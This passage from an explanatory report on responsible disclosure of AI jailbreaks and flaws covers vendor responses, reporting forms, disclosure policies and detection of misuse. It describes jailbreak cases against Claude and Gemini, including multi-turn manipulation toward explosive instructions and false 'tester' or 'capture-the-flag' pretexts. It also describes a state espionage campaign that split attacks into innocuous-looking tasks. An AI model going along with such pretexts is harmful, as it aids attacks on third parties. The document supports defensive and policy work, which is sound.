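| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | No statement received |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | No statement received |
| X | 8 April | 17 | No statement received |

Microsoft makes Copilot but isn't in the list of companies, so the notice doesn't show when anyone told Microsoft about the flaw or what it replied.

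DeepSeek thanked the center but disagreed about what it had found. It said the model had invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example, so nothing had leaked. It considered the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack", not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protection. The center recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same notice lists its product among those affected. The two entries are consistent if "Not Affected" means only that there was no leak or design fault, since DeepSeek more or less conceded that the jailbreak worked.

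The notice also states that "various" companies had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. Perhaps others replied privately or changed their products without replying, but a customer reading the notice can't tell which of the eight products are now safer. The coordinator spared the two finders from each having to contact at least seven companies, but had much less success in getting an answer that the public could use.

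### Whether "resolved" meant repaired

In December 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported that Claude was still vulnerable to a jailbreak that a security researcher had disclosed to Anthropic. According to the article, *Anthropic* (2026), which has the byline "newsbot", he had worked with people from Carnegie Mellon's CERT group and found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked both "resolved" after he reported them. A few days before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, he tried one of them, called Inception, again and found that the same prompts still worked. He also complains that the company doesn't answer his emails.

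This is very probably the flaw in the 2025 notice. iGuRu.gr links to an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), a summary of that article by the aggregator AInauten News, names the researcher as Dave Kuszmar. The notice credits Kuszmar with finding a jailbreak of the same name and also lists Claude as vulnerable to two methods.

The source of the claim about a retest is less clear. AInauten News dates the *Spectrum* article to 14 July. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so Kuszmar would have repeated his test in the middle of that month. The July article can't have described that test, so the claim must come from a later update or from something else Kuszmar wrote or said, and it rests on his word. Anthropic's response might change this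 account, but the 2025 notice contains no statement from the company, and iGuRu.gr complains that nobody there is answering.

If the retest happened as described, Anthropic may have blocked the jailbreak on the models it offered in 2025 and lost the protection when it released new ones. It may instead have made the jailbreak less reliable without stopping it, so that a persistent tester would still sometimes succeed. Or somebody may have marked the report "resolved" because the discussion was over. Knowing how many tries Kuszmar made in the original test and the retest would help to distinguish these explanations. A company could prevent much of the confusion by saying what it changed, on which versions, and how often the original prompts now succeed. It could also keep the prompts and run them against each new model before release, as software companies do with old bugs.

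### What AI companies agree to receive

The scope of companies' policies helps explain the silence in the 2025 notice. Piao and colleagues drew their 264 companies from lists of AI products by Gartner, a market research firm, rather than rely on companies' own claims to be in the AI business. Of these companies, 168 had a reporting channel, which ranged from a program that pays bounties to just an email address and a few lines of text. Only 48, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities.

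The study sorts the companies into three groups. The 46 it calls proactive, most of which make models, explain which AI reports they accept. The 115 silent companies, many of which sell applications built on generative models, take reports but don't mention AI. The remaining 103 are restrictive, because they either reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. Since 96 companies had no channel, only about seven can have had one and rejected AI reports. A tester is therefore much more likely to find a policy that doesn't mention AI than one that rules out AI reports.

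Among policies that do address AI, what they accept varies greatly:

| Type of problem | Share that accept it |
|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as access to private data | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 17% |

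These percentages can't be shares of all 264 companies, since so few mention AI at all, and the 27% may represent only a handful. Their order still shows that companies readily accept reports of harm to their own systems and data but are much more reluctant to accept complaints about what the model wrote. Almost any company that accepts reports would welcome one about the address leak, but the fake reviews would often be out of scope.

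Companies that exclude jailbreaks usually argue, as NVIDIA does about CVE numbers, that there is no discrete fix. The phrase in the study's title, that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", expresses this argument. The companies also object that thousands of people can find slightly different versions of the same trick, so a company that pays the first finder has to decide whether the next prompt is a new flaw or an old one in different words.

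Some researchers answer that a flaw should be judged by its result, as Piao and colleagues describe. If a command leaks private data, it makes little difference whether it exploited a database or a language model. This argument is convincing for prompt injection, and most policies that address the subject seem to follow it. It is less convincing for the fake reviews, which leak nothing. The better answer there is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's point that a company can often block a known jailbreak and its close variants, even if it can't prevent new ones.

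Duplicate reports are a problem mainly for payment. A company can accept every report and pay only for the serious ones, as OpenAI tries to do by setting conditions on its safety bounty. Duplicates are also informative, because if 40 strangers report the same trick within a week, attackers have probably found it too.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving 47 of the companies. Most of the incidents concerned the content AI systems produced, while companies and academics concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The incidents come from a public database to which journalists, users and researchers contribute, so it probably overrepresents visible failures. A company that quietly loses data through a prompt injection may never appear in it. Even so, many of the harms people have noticed are of a type they would struggle to report.

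The researchers traced changes in the policies through archived copies. The first mention of AI was in 2018, but companies generally clarified their rules after the academic research and the incidents had appeared. The study describes the policies as of 2025. Some large developers have since widened theirs, but that does not help someone who has found a flaw in a product from one of the 115 silent companies.

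### The 2025 proposal for flaw disclosure

The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed giving AI the reporting arrangements that software security had built up over decades, and extending them to flaws that aren't security faults. The proposal had three parts.

Testers would follow common rules of conduct and send every company a standard report, with the same basic facts in the same order. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering safety problems as well as break-ins, some with bounties, and would protect people who reported in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone whose system might have the flaw.

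The first part would help the garden-shop researcher most directly, because she could send one report to three companies. The second would give the AI company a reason to read it. A broad programme would be expensive, though, and a small company might reasonably prefer to accept reports without paying for them.

The centre is the most ambitious part. VU#667211 suggests that it is needed, because Kuszmar and Liddle had found flaws in products from eight companies and somebody had to tell them all. But a coordinator contacted most of the eight, and the public record contains only one reply. A new centre would have the same trouble getting replies unless developers promised in advance to answer it. It would also hold working jailbreaks for many products, which criminals would want to steal. The centre could reduce that risk by sending the full prompts only to companies that had confirmed they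 were affected, and deleting its own copies afterwards.

### What 12 reporting systems ask for

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an attempt to build part of this. Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 existing systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and databases of AI incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed some form of public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. These are some of the systems, with FLARE-AI for comparison:

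| System | Covers | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Its own vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | 10–12 | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own vulnerabilities | No | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| OpenAI's content report | Its own safety incidents | No | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
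| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | No | 18–20 | 28–45 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents in any system | No | 15 | 53 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | All flaws and incidents in any system | Yes | 7 | 19 | No |
| FLARE-AI | All flaws and incidents in any system | Yes | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A tester who fears losing her account may want to report a flaw anonymously, but then the company can't ask her which settings she used, and she may have no way to learn whether it fixed the flaw. She could ask a coordinator to relay questions between them without revealing her name.

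Longer reporting forms don't cover proportionally more information. OpenAI's seven-field form on Bugcrowd covers 11 of the kinds of information that Longpre and colleagues looked for, while MITRE's 53-field form covers 19. FLARE-AI covers 22, more than any other system, but its designers also drew up the list used to judge it.

Between June and August 2025, the designers of a form for reporting AI flaws consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including nine at AI developers and 14 academics. Red-teamers and security researchers tried the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, which is a fairer test than asking them whether they like the design. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted detail. Security professionals wanted the form to fit existing catalogues of software flaws, and academics wanted it to distinguish harm to one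 person from harm to society.

Some of the organisations consulted, including Hugging Face, Google and Carnegie Mellon's CERT group, also employ authors of the study. Their involvement makes the form more likely to suit the people who have to read the reports, but it also means that an outside test would be useful. Such a test could give the same flaws to two groups of testers, have one group report them through FLARE-AI and the other through the companies' own forms, and compare how quickly engineers could reproduce the flaws from each group's reports.

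### One submission through FLARE-AI

Suppose the garden-shop researcher finds that her review script also works on two rival models. The form for reporting the flaw has eight steps, beginning with a few questions that classify the problem. Her answers determine which later questions she sees. Because she is reporting a possible attack with no known victim, she can skip much of what someone reporting an injury would have to fill in. The form can therefore ask for a good deal of detail in some cases while requiring only six fields.

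She describes the affected systems and the flaw, and adds the versions, dates and success rates from her own records. The system then generates a report in a standard machine-readable format, which a company could load into its own tracking system without retyping.

At the end, she can download the report and send it herself, in which case FLARE-AI neither stores nor forwards it. Or she can have it sent to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models, the second option would spare her from filling in three forms with different questions.

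One submission wouldn't be enough, because the garden shop isn't among FLARE-AI's partners and she still has to write to the owner. She also has to choose the recipients carefully, since every extra organisation that receives a working script is another place it could leak from. An incident database, for example, doesn't need the script.

FLARE-AI's designers developed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, the CERT Coordination Center, MITRE and the OECD, among others, and they say the recipients shown in their paper have really committed to receiving reports. The version they put online with the paper was an early demonstration. There is no record yet of flaws reported through it and repaired, which would be stronger evidence than a commitment to receive reports. For now, a tester could sensibly use the form to write her report, download it, and send it through each company's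 own channel, where she can at least ask for a reply.

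## Deciding what to publish and when

Once the companies have her reports, the garden-shop researcher has to decide what to tell everyone else. The shop has closed the address leak, so she can safely describe it. But the AI company hasn't replied to her report on the script that gets its model to write fake reviews. She could post the script tonight, post it after a deadline, or keep it to herself.

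### What each choice assumes

People who favour publishing at once usually believe that attackers already know about the flaw or soon will, so secrecy mostly keeps defenders ignorant. Their case also depends on users being able to protect themselves, such as by switching off a feature or changing to another product. It can hold even if the company can't fix the flaw, and if the company can, publicity may make it act faster. If attackers probably wouldn't have found the flaw and users can't protect themselves, immediate publication mainly helps attackers.

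A deadline works if the company can fix the flaw in time, the prospect of publicity makes it try, and few attackers find the flaw in the meantime. After a missed deadline, publishing reduces harm only if it speeds up the repair or lets users protect themselves. The tester may have another reason to publish, because companies will learn to ignore her deadlines if she always extends them.

Withholding details of a flaw makes sense if attackers are unlikely to find it on their own and a public warning would help neither the company nor its users. The argument for withholding is strongest when no fix is possible.

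A tester often can't check these assumptions. The Spokesman-Review reports that some people who discover jailbreaks hoard them so they can use the loophole before AI companies close it. A tester who finds no trace of her method online therefore can't conclude that nobody else has it.

The same article reports that the security firm LayerX found a simple way to get Claude to attack a computer network. The method still worked weeks after LayerX told Anthropic about it. Fixing such a flaw might also stop companies from using Claude to test their own defences, so a developer might choose to leave it open even if given more time before publication.

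Publicity can at least prompt a company to reply. In May 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, reported to OpenAI that it had got ChatGPT to produce disturbing images. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI had apparently not responded by 22 June, when Mindgard published its findings. OpenAI later told the BBC that it uses multiple safeguards against such images. The case doesn't show that publicity speeds up repairs.

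### An invented example

Imagine a flaw that attackers misuse twice a day while it is private and 20 times a day once it is public. If the tester says nothing in public, the company fixes it after 400 days. The table compares that with publication on day 60:

| What happens | Misuses before publication | Misuses after publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw stays private and the company fixes it on day 400 | 800 | None | 800 |
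| The tester publishes on day 60 and the company fixes it on day 70 | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| The tester publishes on day 60 and the company still takes until day 400 | 120 | 6,800 | 6,920 |

Publication prevents 480 misuses if it produces a quick repair and adds 6,120 if it doesn't. Publicity makes misuse ten times as frequent, so it has to cut the remaining wait to less than a tenth:

longest acceptable wait after publication = 340 days × (2 ÷ 20) = 34 days

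On these figures, the tester should keep the flaw private if the company would need more than 34 days to fix it even under public pressure.

The example also shows when a deadline is better than immediate publication. If the company always takes ten days to fix a flaw once it is public, publishing on the first day leads to only 200 misuses, fewer than the 320 that follow a 60-day wait. Waiting is worthwhile only if the private report has a good chance of working. Suppose that when it works, the company fixes the flaw on day 30, after 60 misuses. If the chance of that is *p*, the average result of setting a deadline is:

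60*p* + 320(1 − *p*) = 320 − 260*p*

This is below 200 when *p* is above about 46%. A tester might reasonably give a much longer deadline to a company that usually fixes what she reports than to one that never answers.

Publishing a flaw adds less harm if attackers would have found it anyway. Suppose they find it on their own on day 100 and start misusing it 20 times a day. Keeping quiet then leads to 6,200 misuses. Publishing on day 60 without speeding up the repair adds 720 to that total, compared with the 6,120 it would add if attackers never found the flaw on their own.

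A real tester won't know most of these numbers. The company may learn from its logs how often people misuse the flaw now, but nobody can observe in advance how often they would misuse it after publication. The calculation also treats every misuse as equally harmful, which is reasonable for fake reviews but not for poisons, where one success could outweigh thousands of failures. The calculation is most useful for finding which assumption a decision depends on.

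### Flaws with no patch

If nobody can fix the flaw, publishing it cannot speed up a fix. On the same figures, publication adds 18 misuses a day indefinitely, or 6,570 a year. It reduces harm only if the people at risk can block more than 90% of the attempts, which would cut misuses from 20 a day to fewer than two.

People at risk from a flaw can sometimes protect themselves once they know about it. A shop owner who learns that nobody can rule out prompt injection can stop the chatbot from issuing refunds, so that no hidden instruction can get one. But if a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the people who might be poisoned can't use the warning to protect themselves.

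Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to repair because the developer can improve the next version but can't recall existing copies. Someone who wants harmful answers can keep using an old copy, but they can also remove its safeguards altogether, so publishing another jailbreak for that model may add little to what they can do. Publishing the jailbreak matters more if it also works on models they can't download, or if the publication includes the dangerous answer itself.

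A business that runs an open-weight model will want to install a safer version or add a filter if a prompt injection threatens its customers. The developer may not know which businesses have downloaded the model, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them. The warning can explain what to install without including a working attack.

### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets different disclosure rules for different flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of 27 August 2026. It treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that the flaw is undesirable, it could meaningfully help malicious users cause concrete harm soon, and a specific, feasible fix exists. The address leak meets all three conditions. The policy also puts a small minority of safeguard weaknesses in this category, such as universal jailbreaks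 and those that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before it tells the public. If the affected system is already public, Transluce usually won't delay publication more than 60 days after notifying the developer. It will wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It doesn't guarantee the developer the full 60 days and can publish sooner. If it thinks the flaw may affect other systems, it may also send the details to their developers and to the companies that host them.

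The policy classifies universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but a jailbreak with no specific fix would not meet this definition's third condition. Transluce could count blocking the technique as a fix, but the dispute over Kuszmar's reports showed that a block on one version may not last.

Behavioural flaws include most other problems with what a model does, such as flattering users, manipulating them, or responding badly to someone in a mental health crisis. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would protect the public in the meantime.

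A companion chatbot that encourages a teenager to stop eating is a good case for publishing quickly. The teenager's parents could take it away immediately if they knew, and the finding would be of little use to an attacker. Researchers should probably tell the developer too, but there is less reason to make the parents wait 60 days.

Case-by-case judgement makes Transluce less predictable, and an organisation that wants attention could persuade itself that the public needs to know immediately. Transluce could reduce that risk by explaining the timing of each finding when it publishes.

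The policy lists five exceptions. Transluce may withhold dangerous information, such as details that would help someone make a chemical weapon or child abuse material, especially where nobody can patch the system. It may also redact sensitive personal information and hold back some of its attack prompts to check the repair. If a developer blocks the prompts Transluce sent but not the ones it held back, the developer has probably blocked certain wording rather than fixed the underlying problem.

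Another exception lets Transluce skip the advance warning if a developer or provider has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has a pattern of retaliating against testers. This protects testers from companies that might threaten them before they can publish, and it gives companies a reason to treat testers better. But the company's customers bear much of the risk if attackers learn about a flaw before the company does. Read literally, the exception would also cover the garden shop, which has no disclosure policy. Transluce clearly should still warn a shop that is leaking addresses, and the policy allows this because it says only that Transluce "may" skip the warning.

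The remaining exception covers binding agreements. If Transluce has accepted confidentiality in return for special access, it may be unable to follow its policy. In that case, it promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.

### The standard behind it

Transluce wrote the policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. According to Transluce, the requirement is that evaluators publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. Readers can then hold an evaluator to its published policy, but two evaluators could meet the requirement with quite different policies.

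SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause a biological disaster, co-developed AEF-1 and follows different practices. It often tests models before release, so the public can't yet use the system it describes. It shows its reports to developers in advance so they can identify confidential business information for redaction. It has published no equivalent of Transluce's 60-day limit and no explanation of what it would do if a developer ignored a serious flaw.

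SecureBio is more specific about redaction. To decide what is too dangerous to print, it uses an existing list of biological topics that models should refuse, consults academics, civil society and governments, or does both. That is safer than leaving the decision to one tester, who may not recognise which detail a beginner lacks. Developers can't redact a result just because it makes them look bad, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Transluce's policy would be better with a similar disclosure rule, since readers can't otherwise tell whether a missing passage contained a recipe or the main evidence.

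### How much detail to give

The researcher can publish the finding without publishing the script. Her choices, from the least detail to the most, are:

| Level of detail | What she would say about the fake reviews | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A tester got a shop's chatbot to write fake reviews | Customers, and other shops that use the model |
| Success rate | Four usable reviews in 200 attempts, all from one of 20 scripts | Buyers comparing products, regulators and researchers |
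| Method family | The script presented the request as fiction | Other developers, and people who build filters |
| Redacted example | Part of the exchange, without the wording that made it work | Journalists and reviewers checking the claim |
| Full prompt | The script, the settings and every reply | The AI company's engineers, and whoever checks the repair |

These levels are only a rough guide to danger. In the poetry study, naming the family of methods revealed most of the method, which gave attackers a good start. A redacted example is safe only if readers can't easily guess what is missing. For a question about poisons, the answer may be more dangerous than the prompt, so hiding only the prompt could leave the more dangerous part in print.

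Leaving out the script can limit the damage if publicity fails to speed up the repair. In the invented example, suppose announcing the flaw's existence and success rate raises misuse to only three a day. If the company fixes the flaw on day 70, the total is 150. If it takes until day 400, the total is 1,140, compared with 6,920 after full publication. A vague announcement may put less pressure on the company, but a journalist doesn't need the script to ask when the flaw will be fixed.

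*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian government department ISED, recommends a similar division. Evaluators can securely send details of a jailbreak to developers or to public institutions with an established role in AI safety. They should withhold from the public version anything in the measurements, procedure or test questions that could help someone misuse a model. Evaluators can presumably still publish a success rate, since the post also makes transparency the default and recommends a confidence interval for nearly every evaluation. Taken literally, though, the advice might rule it out, because an attacker could use the rate to judge how long to keep trying. AISI's account of discussions in the international network behind the post called what to share "an open question".

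A researcher should first publish less detail than she expects to publish eventually, because she can't take a method back once other people have copied it. She can add the method after the flaw is fixed. People who report on her finding also have to decide what to repeat. Malwarebytes didn't link to Mindgard's post about the ChatGPT images, partly because the images could distress readers even when redacted.

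### Mindgard and Claude

Mindgard had published a more detailed account of a different finding in May 2026. In Mindgard's *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, a tester describes manipulating Claude Sonnet 4.5 over about 25 turns until it gave instructions for an explosive. The post ends with this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Mindgard found the problem |
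| 17 April | It emailed the details to Anthropic's user safety address; the reply treated the message as a complaint about a banned account; Mindgard corrected this and asked Anthropic to pass the report on |
| 22 April | Mindgard told Anthropic that it intended to publish |
| 5 May | Mindgard published |

Anthropic handled this badly, if the timeline is complete. Mindgard says it sent its report to the address that Anthropic's disclosure page gave for safety problems, and the only reply it records is a link to an appeals form. Nothing in the timeline shows that anyone able to fix the problem had read the report before Mindgard published.

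Mindgard's timing is also hard to defend. It waited 69 days to report a problem it considered shocking, then gave Anthropic 18 days. If it had reported the problem the day it found it and set a 60-day deadline, it could have published on 8 April, earlier than it did, and given Anthropic more than three times as long. After the mistaken reply, it could have tried a coordinator or another of Anthropic's channels, but neither appears in the timeline.

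The amount of detail is even more questionable. The text of the post doesn't print the instructions for the explosive, but it quotes many of the tester's messages and explains the purpose of each. Anthropic needed this detail to reproduce the problem. But Mindgard's main advice was that businesses should continuously test AI in their own products, a service it has an interest in promoting. A business could follow that advice knowing only which model failed, what kind of conversation led to the failure and roughly how long it took. A success rate and an expert's view of the instructions would have helped it more than the quoted messages, but the post gives neither.

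Mindgard's detailed public account lets other testers check the claim and lets developers of other models look for the same weakness. Mindgard could have got most of these benefits by publishing only a summary and sending the full conversation to those developers and to an institute such as AISI.

An Anthropic spokesperson told the *New York Times*, whose article The Spokesman-Review reprinted, that Claude has many layers of protection and that bypassing one doesn't bypass the others. This was Anthropic's only public comment in these accounts, and it wasn't about Mindgard. The claim may be true in general, but if Mindgard's account is accurate, the instructions got past every layer active in that conversation.

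### Pliny and Fable 5

The jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator gave Anthropic much less time to respond. Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, Pliny announced on X that the model had been "liberated" and had given useful information on subjects including cyberattacks, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes the evidence as several screenshots and what Pliny said was the model's system prompt. The article mentions no earlier report to Anthropic.

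Anthropic replied that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses were still working. It also said that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources. Anthropic reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

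Getting past the model's refusals is still a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's stronger argument is that this one did little. Some of the answers in the screenshots could have come from Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5's classifiers block a request. But a screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote the text, and only Anthropic can check its logs. Pliny could have settled much of this by giving the complete record to an independent tester, who could have repeated the conversation and had experts judge the answers.

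Whether Pliny should have published immediately depends on who is right about the evidence. If Anthropic is right, the method was familiar and the answers were already public, so the post probably did little harm beyond misleading some readers. If Pliny had found a new way to get dangerous help, posting about it before Anthropic could respond would have been much harder to justify. Anyone who says a jailbreak is extremely dangerous will find it difficult to claim that publishing it at once was harmless.

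A correction may not reach everyone who saw the original claim. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported as fact that someone had got past the restriction on cyberattacks. By then the Amazon finding that led to the export controls was also public, so people could easily have confused the two claims. A tester who publishes quickly can make such confusion less likely by naming the version, saying which safeguards the technique did and didn't get past, and linking to the company's reply.

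### Non-disclosure agreements and payment

A tester who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may have no say over publication, but there are good reasons to sign one. SecureBio, for example, asks to test models without their safety filters, and a company might reasonably want confidentiality before it provides them. Payment can also persuade a skilled tester to spend weeks on a problem she would otherwise ignore, or to report a jailbreak she could have sold.

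But an agreement that never expires removes the deadline. In the invented example, permanent silence leads to 800 misuses, while publication on day 60 could have limited them to 320. Such an agreement may also prevent the tester from warning another developer whose model has the same flaw, or a shop that has built its chatbot on the affected model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about secret bounties is strongest against such agreements, because the public may never learn whether the companies fixed what testers found.

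Keeping a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret serves the public, but permanently hiding that it existed, and whether the company fixed it, mostly serves the company. A tester can therefore accept money for finding a flaw and keeping the prompt confidential, but she should be reluctant to accept it for never mentioning the flaw. Before signing a confidentiality agreement, she could ask for an end date, permission to publish the flaw's existence and repair status, and the right to warn other affected companies and the authorities. If the company refuses all of these, she may do more good by testing the public product without the company's money, though she would give up the access it offers and probably some legal protection.

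The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for similar limits when AI companies invite outside evaluators to work inside them. It says companies should narrow their non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators publish their findings and evidence. Companies should be able to ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. They shouldn't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and such conclusions shouldn't put evaluators' funding at risk. Several signatories run organisations that would do this work, so they would benefit from better terms, but people who rely on their reports would benefit too.

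Evaluators can also have reasons to stay quiet that no contract mentions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access after a critical report. He also criticises its employment question, which covers only whether staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. When METR assessed Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman doesn't show that they changed its findings.

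The question about employment is easy to improve. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. A checklist could use the same period and also ask about job offers. Evaluators' fear of losing access is harder to remove. Guaranteed funding would let an evaluator survive after publishing an unwelcome result, but the company could still choose another evaluator for its next model.

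## Telling research from misuse

The garden-shop researcher looks much like a criminal to the AI company. Someone using the shop's account sent each of 20 scripts asking for fake reviews ten times, as a business that sells reviews might. The messages don't show that the shop agreed to the test or that she will never post the reviews.

A researcher could identify herself at the start of each message, but an attacker can type the same thing. The safeguard would be worthless if the model accepted this claim from everyone, but a model that never accepted it would refuse honest testers too. The company needs evidence from outside the conversation, and often has to act before getting any.

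### Attackers who claimed to be testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected spies using its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and Claude was not given the plan that connected them.

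Much of the work resembled a professional security test. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools, and Claude wrote up its progress as a tester would. The clearest differences were in the targets and in what the group did after getting in. It aimed at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. A tester who has shown that a break-in is possible has no reason to go on as this group did. Claude copied data, sorted it by its value as intelligence and created a hidden account for getting back in. Anthropic also found signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams.

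At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. High volume alone is weak evidence of misuse, because an honest automated test can also send thousands of requests. It is stronger evidence when the requests concern 30 unconnected organisations.

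In November 2025 Google described a simpler deception. A user whom it linked to China asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a computer system that someone had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The user then claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a competition in which people attack practice systems built for the purpose, and Gemini gave useful help. Joyce says the user kept using the story for several weeks. Google disabled the accounts and other resources the user was using. In describing the case, Google doesn't explain how it identified the user, but it acknowledges that the same questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. A filter that checks only the questions therefore can't distinguish an attacker from a contestant.

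Members of an Iranian group told Gemini that they were students working on a final project or writing a paper. The story was plausible, and many students do ask for help with such projects. But the group then asked for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the server controlling their malicious software. The script connected them to a real operation, and Google used the information in it to disrupt the campaign.

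### Signs of good faith

The legal definition of good-faith research depends partly on intent, which nobody can observe directly, though people can check conduct. The AI company sees some of that conduct, but other evidence is available only to a court, an employer or a university's ethics board.

| Sign of good faith | What the AI company can see | Who can check the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A plan written before the test | Nothing, unless the tester sends it in advance | An employer or ethics board; a court, from dated files |
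| Authorisation | A claim, or a document that someone could forge | The person said to have signed it |
| Targets that the tester owns or has consent to test | Names and addresses that appear in the requests | The targets' owners |
| Stopping once the point is proved | Activity on its own service | Other AI companies; the target's own records |
| Safe handling of the output | Almost nothing after the output leaves the service | An employer or ethics board; a court that can order a search |
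| Prompt reporting | Reports sent to its own channels | The shop, a coordinator or another developer |
| No sale or harmful use of the result | Usually nothing | Victims, investigators and courts |

The company that runs the model sees less of the most important evidence than an ethics board or a court can. A researcher and a criminal might both stop after one successful jailbreak, and the criminal would sell it only later. An ethics board can read the researcher's plan and ask where she keeps her files, but it can't easily tell whether she followed the plan. A court can demand the files and question witnesses, but usually long after the company has had to decide what to do about the account.

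Some of these signs are easier to fake than others. Anyone can write a plan, and a patient criminal could report one harmless flaw to build a reputation. Consent from the target is harder to fake if the AI company contacts the target independently. If Anthropic had asked even a few of the 30 organisations whether they had hired GTG-1002, it would probably have found that the group's story was false. Anthropic can't check every user this way, but it could do so before giving an account unusual freedom.

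The absence of a sign of legitimate research is weaker evidence than its presence. A hobbyist may have no written plan because nobody told her to make one, and a frightened tester may delay her report while she looks for a lawyer. HackerOne advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. Asking also leaves a dated record.

The garden-shop researcher could have registered her plan with the AI company in advance, as Longpre and colleagues suggested, and the shop could have confirmed that it was genuine. A reviewer who saw her 200 requests for fake reviews could then have checked them against the plan and the shop's confirmation.

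### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Suppose an AI company has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers and 2,000 to honest testers. Its automated detector flags 90% of the attackers, 60% of the testers and 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but attackers are probably rare on any large service.

| Group | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged | Share of all flags |
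|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 90% | 90 | 4% |
| Testers | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 | 52% |
| Everyone else | 997,900 | 0.1% | about 998 | 44% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | about 2,290 | |

The detector flags nine in ten attackers, but only about one in 25 flagged accounts belongs to an attacker. If the company automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban about 24 innocent users for each attacker. It would also lose more than half of its testers and still miss ten attackers.

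Improving the detector helps less than one might expect. If the company cut false alarms among ordinary users to a tenth, attackers would make up only about 6% of the flags, because the 1,200 testers would still be flagged. Persuading 1,500 of the testers to register, so that the company could review their accounts separately, would help almost as much as cutting the false alarms. Doing both would raise the attackers' share to about 18%. Registered accounts would still need monitoring, since an attacker might register too.

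A low share doesn't mean that the company should ignore the flags. One attacker may harm dozens of organisations, while an innocent user may lose only an afternoon's work. On these numbers, restricting every flagged account does more good than harm if:

harm prevented per attacker ÷ harm done per innocent user > 2,198 ÷ 90 ≈ 24

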